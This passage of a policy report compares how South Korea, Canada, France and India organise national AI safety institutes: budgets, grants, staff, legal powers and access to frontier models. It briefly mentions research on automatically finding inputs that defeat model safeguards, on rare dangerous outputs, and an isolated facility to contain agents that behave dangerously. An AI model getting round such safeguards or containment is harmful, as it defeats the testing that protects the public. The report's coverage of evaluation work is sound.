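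The institute has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that an agent that behaved dangerously there could not reach other systems. The institute would equip the facility with computers and testing tools and share it with Korean companies. The facility would help it test models whose safeguards a developer has removed, which Lee's office said the present equipment could not test adequately. Developers might also be more willing to lend unfinished models to a tester that could contain them.

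The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important models, and Kim has said that South Korea would offer itself as a third-country evaluator if the need arose. He called this a hope, and said that South Korea would first need frontier technology and the skill to evaluate it. China would also have to accept a close American ally as neutral, which seems harder than hiring more testers. In August 2026 Kim told the British officials who coordinate the International Network that his institute would join a shared system of evaluation.

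### The AI Basic Act and proposals for change

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The OECD lists the institute among the bodies the act establishes, although the institute had already been operating for more than a year. The act sets transparency and safety duties for certain AI systems, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government promised a grace period of at least a year before enforcing them.

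Legal recognition did not make the institute a regulator. Kim said it cannot license or stop a release. Its staff assess risks and supply evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. Kim wants reporting and cooperation procedures that would let the institute obtain an AI system's activity logs after an accident, including one abroad that harms people in South Korea. Investigators could then tell whether the user gave a harmful instruction or the system made a bad decision.

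Lawmakers introduced nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to inews24's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One, from Kim Seong-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and supervise models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Designation would probably create testing work for the institute, as Japan's draft law could for J-AISI, but six evaluators would struggle to assess more than a few models a year.

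The government's plans are compatible with Lee's proposal. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework under which the government would generally amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws rather than write new ones, OhmyNews reported. Defence and national security, however, will have separate legislation. That could complicate matters for the institute, because its legal basis is in the AI Basic Act but much of its testing concerns cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

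The ministry also set up a review of the act with more than 40 experts, whose proposals were due in the second half of 2026. A task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to recommend ten additions to the national AI plan. As of early December, neither appears to have led to a decision to enlarge the institute or move it out of ETRI. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 3.2 trillion won for all public research institutes, according to Segye Ilbo's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조*. That sum covers much more than AI, so it doesn't show whether the evaluation office will grow.

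## A funded research programme: Canada

Canada began with research grants rather than a testing team. When the federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, it divided the work among an office in the innovation department, a charity that funds research, and government laboratories. The charity received more than half of the money, so much of the institute's budget pays people at universities.

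### Who does what with CA$50 million

The institute's first budget was CA$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for industry and research. A dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and works with foreign institutes.

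The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto charity, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council (NRC), a federal body with its own laboratories, carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists CIFAR's share as CA$27 million from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The remaining CA$23 million has to cover the NRC's projects, the office and any other costs.

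Under the agreement, ISED expects CIFAR to build knowledge and skills, bring institutions together, inform policymakers and help train and keep specialists. CIFAR could do this without anyone testing a model for the government. At the launch, The Logic, a Canadian business news site, noted the contrast with the British and American institutes.

The Centre for Future Generations called Canada's funding "comparatively modest, but stable". The CA$10 million a year was somewhat less than the US centre's US$10 million, but Canada had committed the money for five years.

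### From a call to a grant

Giving the research money to CIFAR saved time because CIFAR had been the government's partner in the national AI strategy since 2017, so it already knew the researchers and had ways of paying them. CIFAR steers the programme with three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The programme's co-directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, come from Mila and Vector.

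CIFAR publishes a call for proposals, researchers apply, and the winners do the work at their own universities. Hemmadi (2025) reported in January that the programme would fund year-long projects on subjects such as identifying AI-generated content. CIFAR announced the first ten projects that June, less than seven months after the institute's launch (Brooks, 2025). Three more rounds followed.

| Announced | Type of grant | Projects | Money | Main subjects |
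|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst, for risky new ideas | 10 | CA$100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, robustness, AI agents |
| November 2025 | Solution Network, for longer team projects | 2 | CA$700,000 each over two years | Fake evidence in courts, dialect bias |
| February 2026 | Canadian part of the UK-led Alignment Project | 4 | CA$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second | Statistics and theory of AI alignment |
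| March 2026 | Catalyst, led by social scientists and humanities scholars | 8 | Over CA$1 million in total | Persuasion, certification, Indigenous governance |

Each of the ten teams in the first round included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair (a research post that CIFAR already funded) and someone from Amii, Mila or Vector. This shows that an existing research funder can reach established scientists quickly, but also that the first grants stayed among researchers CIFAR knew well.

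CIFAR's next Catalyst call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), widened that group by asking for proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Only two of the eight winning teams listed a CIFAR chair (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One team will test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions more than a single conversation does. Another will study when a chatbot's imitation of empathy leads people to make worse medical decisions.

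Few of these questions involve the weapons and cyber tests that take up much of the UK institute's time. The co-directors had said in February 2025 that they would start with known and emerging risks rather than threats to human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). That same month, Britain told its institute to stop focusing on bias, and Canada later funded research on it.

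The programme has awarded small sums. The 12 projects of 2025 cost CA$2.4 million, and the two rounds of early 2026 brought the total to a little over CA$4 million. That is about 15 per cent of CIFAR's CA$27 million, awarded over about a third of the agreement's term. CIFAR has other costs, probably including work at the three national institutes, so it may have spent some of the remaining money. The programme was quicker to choose its first projects than to commit large amounts.

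The individual grants also limit what a team can do. A team that spent a whole CA$100,000 Catalyst grant on the two postdoctoral researchers it was allowed would pay each CA$50,000 and have nothing left for computing power.

### Two projects and their results

CIPHER, one of the first Catalyst projects, is a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining human experts with an AI system that handles several kinds of media. The experts' knowledge helps train the system, and the team plans to give it to civil society organisations around the world to detect and counter coordinated disinformation.

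*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that CIPHER was still in development in January 2026, seven months into the grant. The tool addresses a risk that ministers stressed at the institute's launch, when they spoke of disinformation and election interference. But it examines what people do with AI and other media, so it would not help the government find out what a new frontier model can do.

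The dialect project is closer to model testing and concerns Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks* that language models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for offensive language. A moderation system built on such a model could remove harmless posts. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University lead the team, which includes researchers from two Nigerian universities.

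The team plans to build the first benchmarks for bias and safety in Pidgin, and volunteers in Nigeria will help check both the data and the models. A tester could give a model the same harmless sentences in Pidgin and in standard English and compare how often it calls each version offensive. The team will publish the benchmarks with tools for reducing the bias, so a government could use them on any model it has access to. The work runs until about the end of 2027, so Canada does not yet have a finished test.

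The other network is building a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence. Maura Grossman, the network's co-director, wants the tool to show users when its results are uncertain, because many of them will not have a lawyer.

Some smaller grants may prove more useful to people who test frontier models. Gauthier Gidel of Mila is looking for an efficient, automatic way to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a grant to Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Statistical methods that estimate such rates from less data would help every institute, including those with far more computing power than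 Canada's.

Jiang's grant is one of four that Canada contributed to the Alignment Project. The Canadian institute pledged CA$1 million in July 2025 and paid it through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The four grants use CA$660,000 in their first year. Unless CIFAR finds more money, only two of them could continue for a second year on the remaining CA$340,000. Grantees also receive computing resources, which a Catalyst grant would barely cover.

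### Testers outside government

Staff numbers have grown most clearly at the national institutes. In 2025, Amii set up a five-person trust and safety team with a leader, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026, *Amii Trust & Safety*). The team plans to study weaknesses in frontier models and test new safeguards. It has almost as many people as South Korea had evaluating models, but Amii spent 2025 mainly on hiring and planning.

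Vector assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. This assessment is the programme's closest equivalent to the comparisons that the UK institute and US centre publish. Because Vector employs the researchers, they could examine a confidential model for the government only if both Vector and the developer agreed.

By CIFAR's count, more than 55 experts took part in the research programme in its first year. They could later advise the government or join it, and an institute might want to hire the postdoctoral researchers in particular. But a one-year fellowship gives those researchers no reason to wait for a government job, and American companies can recruit them as easily as the government can.

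### What the government can do itself

The NRC is the main source of technical capacity inside government. It had been doing applied AI research for more than 20 years when the institute opened. By late 2025 the institute had begun 13 projects under its agreement with the NRC, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The projects covered deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models.

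The institute also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the International Network's joint multilingual tests of models, which Singapore and Britain led. It is unclear from ISED's briefing whether government staff ran the models or only supplied and checked the translations, which needs much less technical capacity.

In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still describing its "in-house expertise" without saying how many staff it had. It had published research agendas and agreements with other countries, but no evaluation of a named frontier model. Its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, came out on 8 July, 20 months after the institute launched. The post advises evaluators to report enough detail for others to understand and trust their results. The UK AI Security Institute summarises it as a case for maximum transparency.

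Before the Canadian institute opened, Canada and Britain agreed to exchange staff, and the UK institute was to share its priority access to national computers, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*. The offer of computing access covered joint research, so Canada would still need its own secure machines to test a model that a developer had lent to Canada alone.

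In 2025 the institute signed a memorandum on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models. The government has since announced that it will invest up to CA$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). As an investor, the government can ask for access more easily, but it also has a reason to hope for good results. Foreign companies and the public might therefore trust a Canadian evaluation of Cohere more if another country's institute took part.

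### OpenAI, Mythos and the limits of access

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March and then announced that he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise him.

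On 10 April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Less than three weeks later he said the institute was still working out what OpenAI would hand over, including sensitive information about its algorithms, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

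Keeping an office in the department was useful because Solomon could give it an urgent job and negotiate with OpenAI on its behalf, which he could hardly have done for a university laboratory with a grant. But the job was to review how a company decides when to call the police, not to test an unreleased model. The institute also had no legal right to the documents. An earlier AI bill had failed when Parliament closed in January 2025, and Solomon did not plan to revive it.

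In June 2026 Anthropic let Canada's federal government use Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, to look for security flaws in government systems. The access went through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre defends government networks, so it was a sensible choice for this work. But finding flaws with a model is different from measuring how dangerous the model is, and the arrangement gave the safety institute no known part in either.

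BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* pointed out that Canada still depended on the will of an American company. A different kind of host would not have removed that dependence, since even the UK institute risked losing early access that September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

### More money in 2026, and a larger bet elsewhere

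The government moved the institute towards testing in June 2026, when it promised in its new national AI strategy to expand the institute's ability to conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie put the investment at CA$50 million. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* listed it among the strategy's new commitments, so it probably doubles the institute's original CA$50 million. The same strategy set aside CA$130 million to turn AI research into businesses.

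The promise is the strongest official sign that Canada wants its institute to do more than give grants, but it does not specify who will do the evaluations. If the money goes to the NRC or the ISED office, Canada could hire its own evaluators. If it goes through CIFAR, the new evaluators may again work for universities and the national institutes.

Ottawa's largest investment in AI safety went to LawZero, a Montreal research organisation separate from the institute, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. The government announced CA$150 million for LawZero in September, and Germany added €100 million. Bengio had received one of the institute's CA$100,000 Catalyst grants the year before. When reporters asked Solomon later that month whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he cited the investment in Bengio's work (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working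 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). LawZero may produce better safeguards than any government laboratory could, but because it develops AI itself, it cannot easily also serve as the government's independent tester.

The institute received another CA$2 million on 3 December, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, attackers had breached a federal export control system, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations. The money will pay for research on AI-enabled attacks, the security of AI agents and how to detect threats earlier. The NRC already handles cybersecurity projects for the institute, so it could start this work without waiting for another call for proposals.

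## A network of existing agencies: France

France already had public laboratories that examined AI systems, so on 31 January 2025 the government linked four public bodies under a common name, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together existing national specialists. The launch came days before an international AI summit in Paris and ten weeks after France took its seat in the International Network.

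INESIA has no legal personality and its launch created no new entity, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview with two managers at the national computer science institute. Its members or a ministry therefore have to employ the testers and sign any agreement with an AI company.

In *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the French government called the institute a first in Europe. The UK institute was fifteen months older, so the claim can be true only within the EU.

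### Four members and two supervisors

Two government bodies steer INESIA, according to LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory. One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The other is the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business.

| Member | What it brings | Legal role |
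|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of attacks and defences | Regulates cybersecurity |
| Inria, the computer science institute | Research teams | Research, no regulatory role |
| LNE, the metrology laboratory | Long experience of testing AI systems | Testing, no regulatory role |
| PEReN, a digital regulation unit at the economy ministry | Technical analysis of online platforms | Supports regulators |

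LNE has the longest testing record. It reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, or up to about 100 a year, in language processing, image processing and robotics. The US centre had completed just over 40 by May 2026. But most of LNE's work predates today's frontier models, and a test of a speech recogniser counts the same in the total as a simulated attack on a corporate network. The figure is good evidence that LNE can measure AI systems well, but weaker evidence that its staff can find out whether a chatbot would help build a weapon.

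ANSSI brings the security expertise, but its staff also have to protect the nation's critical computer systems. Regulation is one of five missions in its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, and that work is growing. A bill before parliament would put about 15,000 organisations under cybersecurity rules enforced by ANSSI, with fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most critical of them. According to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, the rules might also apply to companies that develop AI tools. They would cover how well such a company protects itself, but would not give ANSSI a right to test its models.

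Inria and PEReN have experience testing companies' algorithms without needing the companies' permission. Inria's Regalia project, which began in 2020 and works with PEReN, builds software that works out how the algorithms of companies such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers. Frontier models are harder to study from outside, because a developer can close an account or keep a model unreleased.

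Inria had separate agreements with the other three members for several years, and had worked with them on AI evaluation for more than a year before the launch. INESIA mainly added joint steering and a name the members could use abroad.

### Borrowed staff, shared money

INESIA receives money from France 2030, the state's investment programme, which also pays for many other technologies. The clearest figure for funding in INESIA's field dates from September 2026, when Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is probably the research programme that Inria listed among INESIA's missions in 2025, although LaLIST does not connect the two. Even if Inria spent the full €13.5 million in one year, that would be less than a fifth of the UK institute's annual budget.

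In *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, a review of the 2026 budget for the prime minister's services, Senator Michel Masset (2025) reported 18 additional posts for the SGDSN and linked them to cybersecurity and foreign interference rather than AI testing. INESIA's projects therefore rely largely on people its members already employ, who also have other work. Counting the institute's staff would mean adding up parts of many people's time, so France has no figure comparable to South Korea's six evaluators or Britain's roughly one hundred technical specialists.

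### Eleven projects for 2026 and 2027

INESIA's members worked without a full roadmap for their first year and published one in early 2026. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA : l’INESIA précise ses missions* (2026) describes its eleven projects. Four support regulators, three concern the risks of advanced AI, and the others cover open technical competitions and shared resources.

The emphasis on regulators comes from the EU's AI Act. Inria described this emphasis as INESIA's main difference from other safety institutes, because INESIA covers every type of system the act regulates, including ordinary software that sorts job applications or checks machinery. Its members are to supply measurements and test procedures for the act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and transparency. France has named at least 16 authorities to enforce the act, and INESIA is to give them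 evaluation tools. Another of the four projects is a quarterly meeting where the DGE tells members about changes in how the act is applied, so not all four projects are technical work.

Another project tests detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, the state service that watches for foreign interference online, plan an open-source reference library. Testers can run a detector on material whose origin they know, then count the fakes it misses and the genuine items it flags. Even a low rate of false flags matters when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fake images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. If one image in a hundred is fake, 10,000 images produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged images are fake. A regulator that knew only the 90 per cent figure would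 overestimate how reliable the detector's flags are.

The project closest to ANSSI's older work is SEPIA, on the security of AI products, which ANSSI has led since 2025. Its specialists list known attacks on AI systems and the defences against each, then use these lists to develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a product as an attacker would. Outside auditors, probably certified by ANSSI, will carry out the tests. Inria, LNE, existing security-testing laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency also take part. SEPIA could create a large pool of testers, but they would examine commercial products that use AI, and most would work outside government.

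The three projects on advanced AI come closest to the work of the British and American institutes. INESIA's members want an independent check on developers' risk assessments of their own models, such as those by OpenAI and Anthropic. LeMagIT noted that outsiders usually had to accept the developer's word on the gravest risks, including cyber-attacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The UK institute's published tests are an exception. INESIA plans to start by choosing the most relevant research, assessing ways to reduce the risks and building test data. It plans the same for AI agents, and the third project is to strengthen France's place in the International Network.

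Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, said that the roadmap would give France the means to evaluate the most advanced systems. Much of the roadmap is preparation for those evaluations. A working group is to design and install the necessary computers and software, along with datasets and rankings of models. LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important results.

Inria had also promised in 2025 to publish a ranking of models' performance in French, working with LNE, Hugging Face (a model-sharing platform) and others. One of the tests was to use questions from the baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam. Such a ranking helps companies choose a model by comparing general ability in French, but a high score would be weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

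### What the network sped up

Supporters of a network expect it to start with working laboratories instead of vacancies, and France's largely did. On 7 February 2025, a week after the launch, ANSSI presented a joint analysis of cyber risks to AI systems, co-signed by Inria, LNE and PEReN along with 19 foreign partners. South Korea's institute, by comparison, opened with eight borrowed staff and a plan to hire more.

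That example also weakens the case for INESIA, because ANSSI must have begun the analysis well before the institute existed. The members could already cooperate on a subject that mattered to all of them. Attributing work to the institute is even harder in China, where an association gives a common name to laboratories that were already working.

A network should also avoid duplication, and SEPIA is the best evidence that it does. A new institute would have needed its own security specialists, test laboratories and links to the defence ministry, and would have competed with ANSSI for staff. Instead, ANSSI, which already runs security certification, can extend it to AI.

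INESIA's supervisors can redirect the staff of some members more easily than others. The SGDSN, one of the supervisors, can give orders to ANSSI, which belongs to it, and PEReN sits in the same ministry as the DGE. Inria and LNE are public institutions with their own management, so the supervisors would have to persuade or pay them. Japan has a similar difficulty with the national laboratories around J-AISI, but J-AISI, unlike INESIA, has a single secretariat of about 30 people who can be held to account for its programme.

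An urgent test of a confidential model would expose the weakness. One member would have to sign the agreement with the developer, and if ANSSI signed, it would need the developer's consent before showing the model to Inria or LNE. Each body would then decide which of its own projects to delay. The existing agreements between the members would help, but a team with one director could take a single morning to decide which projects to delay.

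Competing emergencies are a more immediate threat. After a series of cyber-attacks in 2026, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, gathered five ministers at the SGDSN on 19 November and called the threat unprecedented. Alliancy's *Menace cyber "grave et inédite"* reports that he chose to direct state digital spending to protection rather than new uses of technology. ANSSI has to respond to such attacks, prepare to supervise thousands of organisations and lead SEPIA, and these jobs partly require the same kinds of specialist. There is no evidence so far that ANSSI has taken people off INESIA's projects, but its staff, unlike the UK institute's testers, have to defend government networks.

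By late 2026 the network had a stronger record in cybersecurity and measurement than in frontier testing. It took a year to publish a full programme, and Inria's €13.5 million research effort began only when the roadmap had 15 months left. Funding, as well as the network structure, could explain some of this delay. LeMagIT points out that the members had been active in 2025, and that INESIA was no longer really late for its regulatory tasks because the EU had itself been slow to apply the AI Act.

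### Developers, Brussels and the missing powers

Access to models remained a problem in November 2026. Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, said then that Inria needed its own test methods, because developers would find it worth talking to evaluators who had something they lacked. In Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*, he also said that evaluation would remain impossible if developers refused to share information such as model weights, and that Inria had to build closer relations with them. He proposed to gain access through scientific credibility, which a network of established laboratories can offer more easily than a new office.

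American restrictions on Mythos in June 2026 barred every foreign national from using the model until the end of the month, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Neither the credibility of France's agencies nor a different arrangement of them would have prevented this.

France has its own developer, Mistral, which publishes many models that anyone can download, so INESIA's members could test these without asking the company. An outside assessment would be useful. In July 2026 Mistral came last of nine companies in a ranking of AI risk management by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Mistral objected that the method penalised open models, and the group said Mistral had not answered its questionnaire. But the DGE, which helps to steer INESIA, also exists to support French companies, so critics could question a favourable result, as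 they could if Canada's institute assessed Cohere.

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal authority that INESIA lacks. It supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI. INESIA's tools for French regulators therefore support national oversight, and its research on advanced models could also help the AI Office.

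France and Germany took a step in that direction on 17 July 2026, when they agreed in Bonn to have their evaluation bodies cooperate more closely and to strengthen the AI Office's expertise. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that the declaration included no projects or money. If the AI Office later asked INESIA's members to examine models on its behalf, they might gain access under European law, a firmer basis than the voluntary agreements the UK institute depends on, without any change to INESIA's status.

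President Emmanuel Macron also sought voluntary commitments, bringing together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes him announcing that all had promised better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. Seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports no timetable or penalties. The British and Japanese prime ministers used the occasion to offer or cite their institutes' expertise, while Macron's announcement did not mention INESIA.

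### Does France need a separate body?

Proposals for a stronger institution came before INESIA. In January 2024 the parliamentary commission for digital and postal affairs, CSNP (2024), asked for an independent national AI authority. The think tank Institut Montaigne also wanted one, arguing in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. It proposed an authority that would assess leading AI systems and help companies manage risks, starting with an evaluation centre to open in 2024. A year later, the government linked existing evaluators instead of creating the authority.

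Critics have since faulted France's wider AI policy more than INESIA's legal form. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), judged the policy's governance still complex, despite some successful coordination. It also found that the state had planned to spend €1.1 billion on AI from 2023 to 2025, a third less than first announced, and had used only 35 per cent of that by the middle of 2025. Another body could complicate that system further, and a larger budget would help little if it were spent as slowly.

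Masset was concerned about the regulators' staffing. CNIL, the data protection authority, estimated that it needed 15 more people in 2026 for its duties under the AI Act and was due to receive none. He proposed giving it ten. Regulators without enough specialists will rely more heavily on INESIA's tools, which its members' staff must build alongside their other work.

Besides keeping the network or creating an independent authority, France could follow Britain and give INESIA its own director, budget and testers inside the SGDSN or the economy ministry, without making it a separate legal entity. The host could sign contracts for it, and the four members could keep supplying specialists. This would not make INESIA independent of ministers, since a directorate answers to them.

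The government has meanwhile created a dedicated authority called ARIANE. But *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) found that the 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October, contained no article on AI, and that the €655 million the prime minister had promised in June did not clearly appear in it. If ARIANE takes over testing advanced models, it could become the institution that the CSNP and Institut Montaigne wanted. If it only coordinates or supervises, it will need INESIA's members to do the technical work.

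Security work may attract money sooner. In October, Macron devoted a defence council, which the SGDSN prepares, to AI. The government has set aside €200 million from France 2030 for using AI to detect, simulate and respond to cyber-attacks. This money could benefit ANSSI but does not pay for evaluating frontier models. On 3 December, La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that recruitment was still lagging as the government struggled to strengthen the state's cyber services.

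## A central office with partner institutions: India

On 30 January 2025, the day before France launched INESIA, India announced an AI safety institute with a more centralised design. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, described a hub-and-spoke model in which partner universities, companies and public laboratories would carry out the projects. The hub would decide which partner did what, whereas French agencies have to agree on a shared programme. By late 2026 the government had 13 research projects in place but had not finished setting up the hub.

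The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the government approved in March 2024 to expand the country's computing power, datasets and AI industry. The Mission is run by IndiaAI, a division of Digital India Corporation, which answers to the electronics ministry (MeitY), according to the ministry's press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The institute therefore has three organisations above it, and J-AISI blamed a similar number of layers for its own slowness. But the Indian institute's host already knew how to run a call for research proposals.

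### Three calls for proposals

IndiaAI was funding safety research before the institute existed. NDTV reported in October 2024 that IndiaAI had chosen its first eight projects. That December, the government said in a written answer to the upper house of parliament that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on how a safety institute should work (Rajya Sabha, 2024). A second call for projects was already open when Vaishnaw announced the institute, so the institute inherited most of its research programme.

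| Call | Dates | What it offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for projects | Winners chosen by October 2024 | Support for a single project | Eight projects |
| Second call for projects | 10 December 2024 to 9 February 2025 | Support for a single project | Five projects, announced in October 2025 |
| Call for partners | 9 May to 9 July 2025 | A dedicated "cell" of the institute at the partner | Institute still not formally set up in October 2026 |

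The second call drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI chose five, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The selection took eight months from the deadline.

In the first round, IndiaAI chose a team at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur to work on machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. The team wants to do this in open models while harming their other abilities as little as possible. Testers can check the result by asking the model about the deleted subject and comparing its scores on ordinary benchmarks before and after. If the method works well, developers could use it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they publish its weights.

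Other first-round teams work on bias in medical diagnosis, on privacy, and on a toolkit that lets citizens help audit the algorithms that make decisions about them. A team in Delhi planned a fairness certificate. An assessor would rate the risk of bias, work out how to measure it, and run the tests. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, joined this project and two others, so some of the research may be used in official standards.

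Three of the five winners in the second round are building deepfake detectors. IIT Mandi is working with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh to detect fake video and audio and forged signatures. IIT Kharagpur is building a real-time detector for cloned voices, which could be useful during a fraudulent phone call. Since February 2026, the ministry has also placed extra duties on online platforms that carry synthetic content, so there would be demand for a reliable detector.

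The fourth project concerns gender bias in language models for agriculture. A tester could ask such a model the same question about a crop loan twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the advice. The fifth, called Anvil, is a tool for finding security weaknesses in generative AI.

Open competition left gaps in the programme. According to the Press Information Bureau, IndiaAI had invited proposals on several themes, which MeitY listed as watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. The list of winners has no project on watermarking or risk assessment. A hub with its own staff could have worked on either subject itself or asked a partner to do so.

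### Cells at the partners

The call for partners was meant to let the hub assign work to them. Under IndiaAI's published rules, each chosen partner would set up a cell, and the institute would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise and what they had offered to do. Together the cells would form the institute's "decentralised capacity". A partner's tasks could change as AI changed, which is harder under a grant for one fixed project.

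Universities, public laboratories, start-ups, private companies, trusts and government agencies could all apply. This range would help the institute find skills that the government lacks. But a company that develops AI could also host a cell, and the hub would then have to keep it out of evaluations of its own and its rivals' products.

A university can easily study a chatbot that the public already uses. But with an unreleased model, the hub would face the same problem as France's agencies, because the developer would have to approve every cell that handled it.

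### Why India put domestic problems first

IndiaAI said it used partners to draw on the abilities of the wider research community. That makes sense because India's specialists are so widely spread. The teams it chose work in places from Jodhpur in the west to Kharagpur in the east, and probably few of their members would leave a university post and their students for a contract job in New Delhi. The design also let India start research before hiring anyone at the central office.

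The domestic agenda follows from the view that tests designed abroad miss harms in India. MeitY promised research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study digest for civil service candidates, also links the institute's design to gaps in the data and mentions start-ups building datasets in Indian languages.

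This agenda is also practical for a country that is outside the International Network and has no legal right to inspect foreign models. A researcher can measure gender bias in a farming chatbot without the cooperation of the company that built the underlying model. The results would also be useful to other developing countries, which the institute wants to serve.

None of the 13 project titles, however, names an Indian language, although the same bias or safety test can give different results in Hindi, Tamil and English. More of the language work seems to come from the Mission's model-building programme. In November 2026 the ministry presented EKA-1, a model that the Bengaluru company Socket AI built to handle more than 100 Indian and foreign languages as well as programming languages. Someone still has to write the tests for it.

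### The missing hub

In May 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, IndiaAI advertised for a director. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) describes a single contract post in New Delhi, with applications due by 2 June. The director was to settle the institute's scope of work, get the hub and spokes running, recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and oversee model evaluations and red teaming. The institute therefore did not yet have a final remit and probably had few or no staff of its own. Two months earlier, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) had described the institute as if it were already operating.

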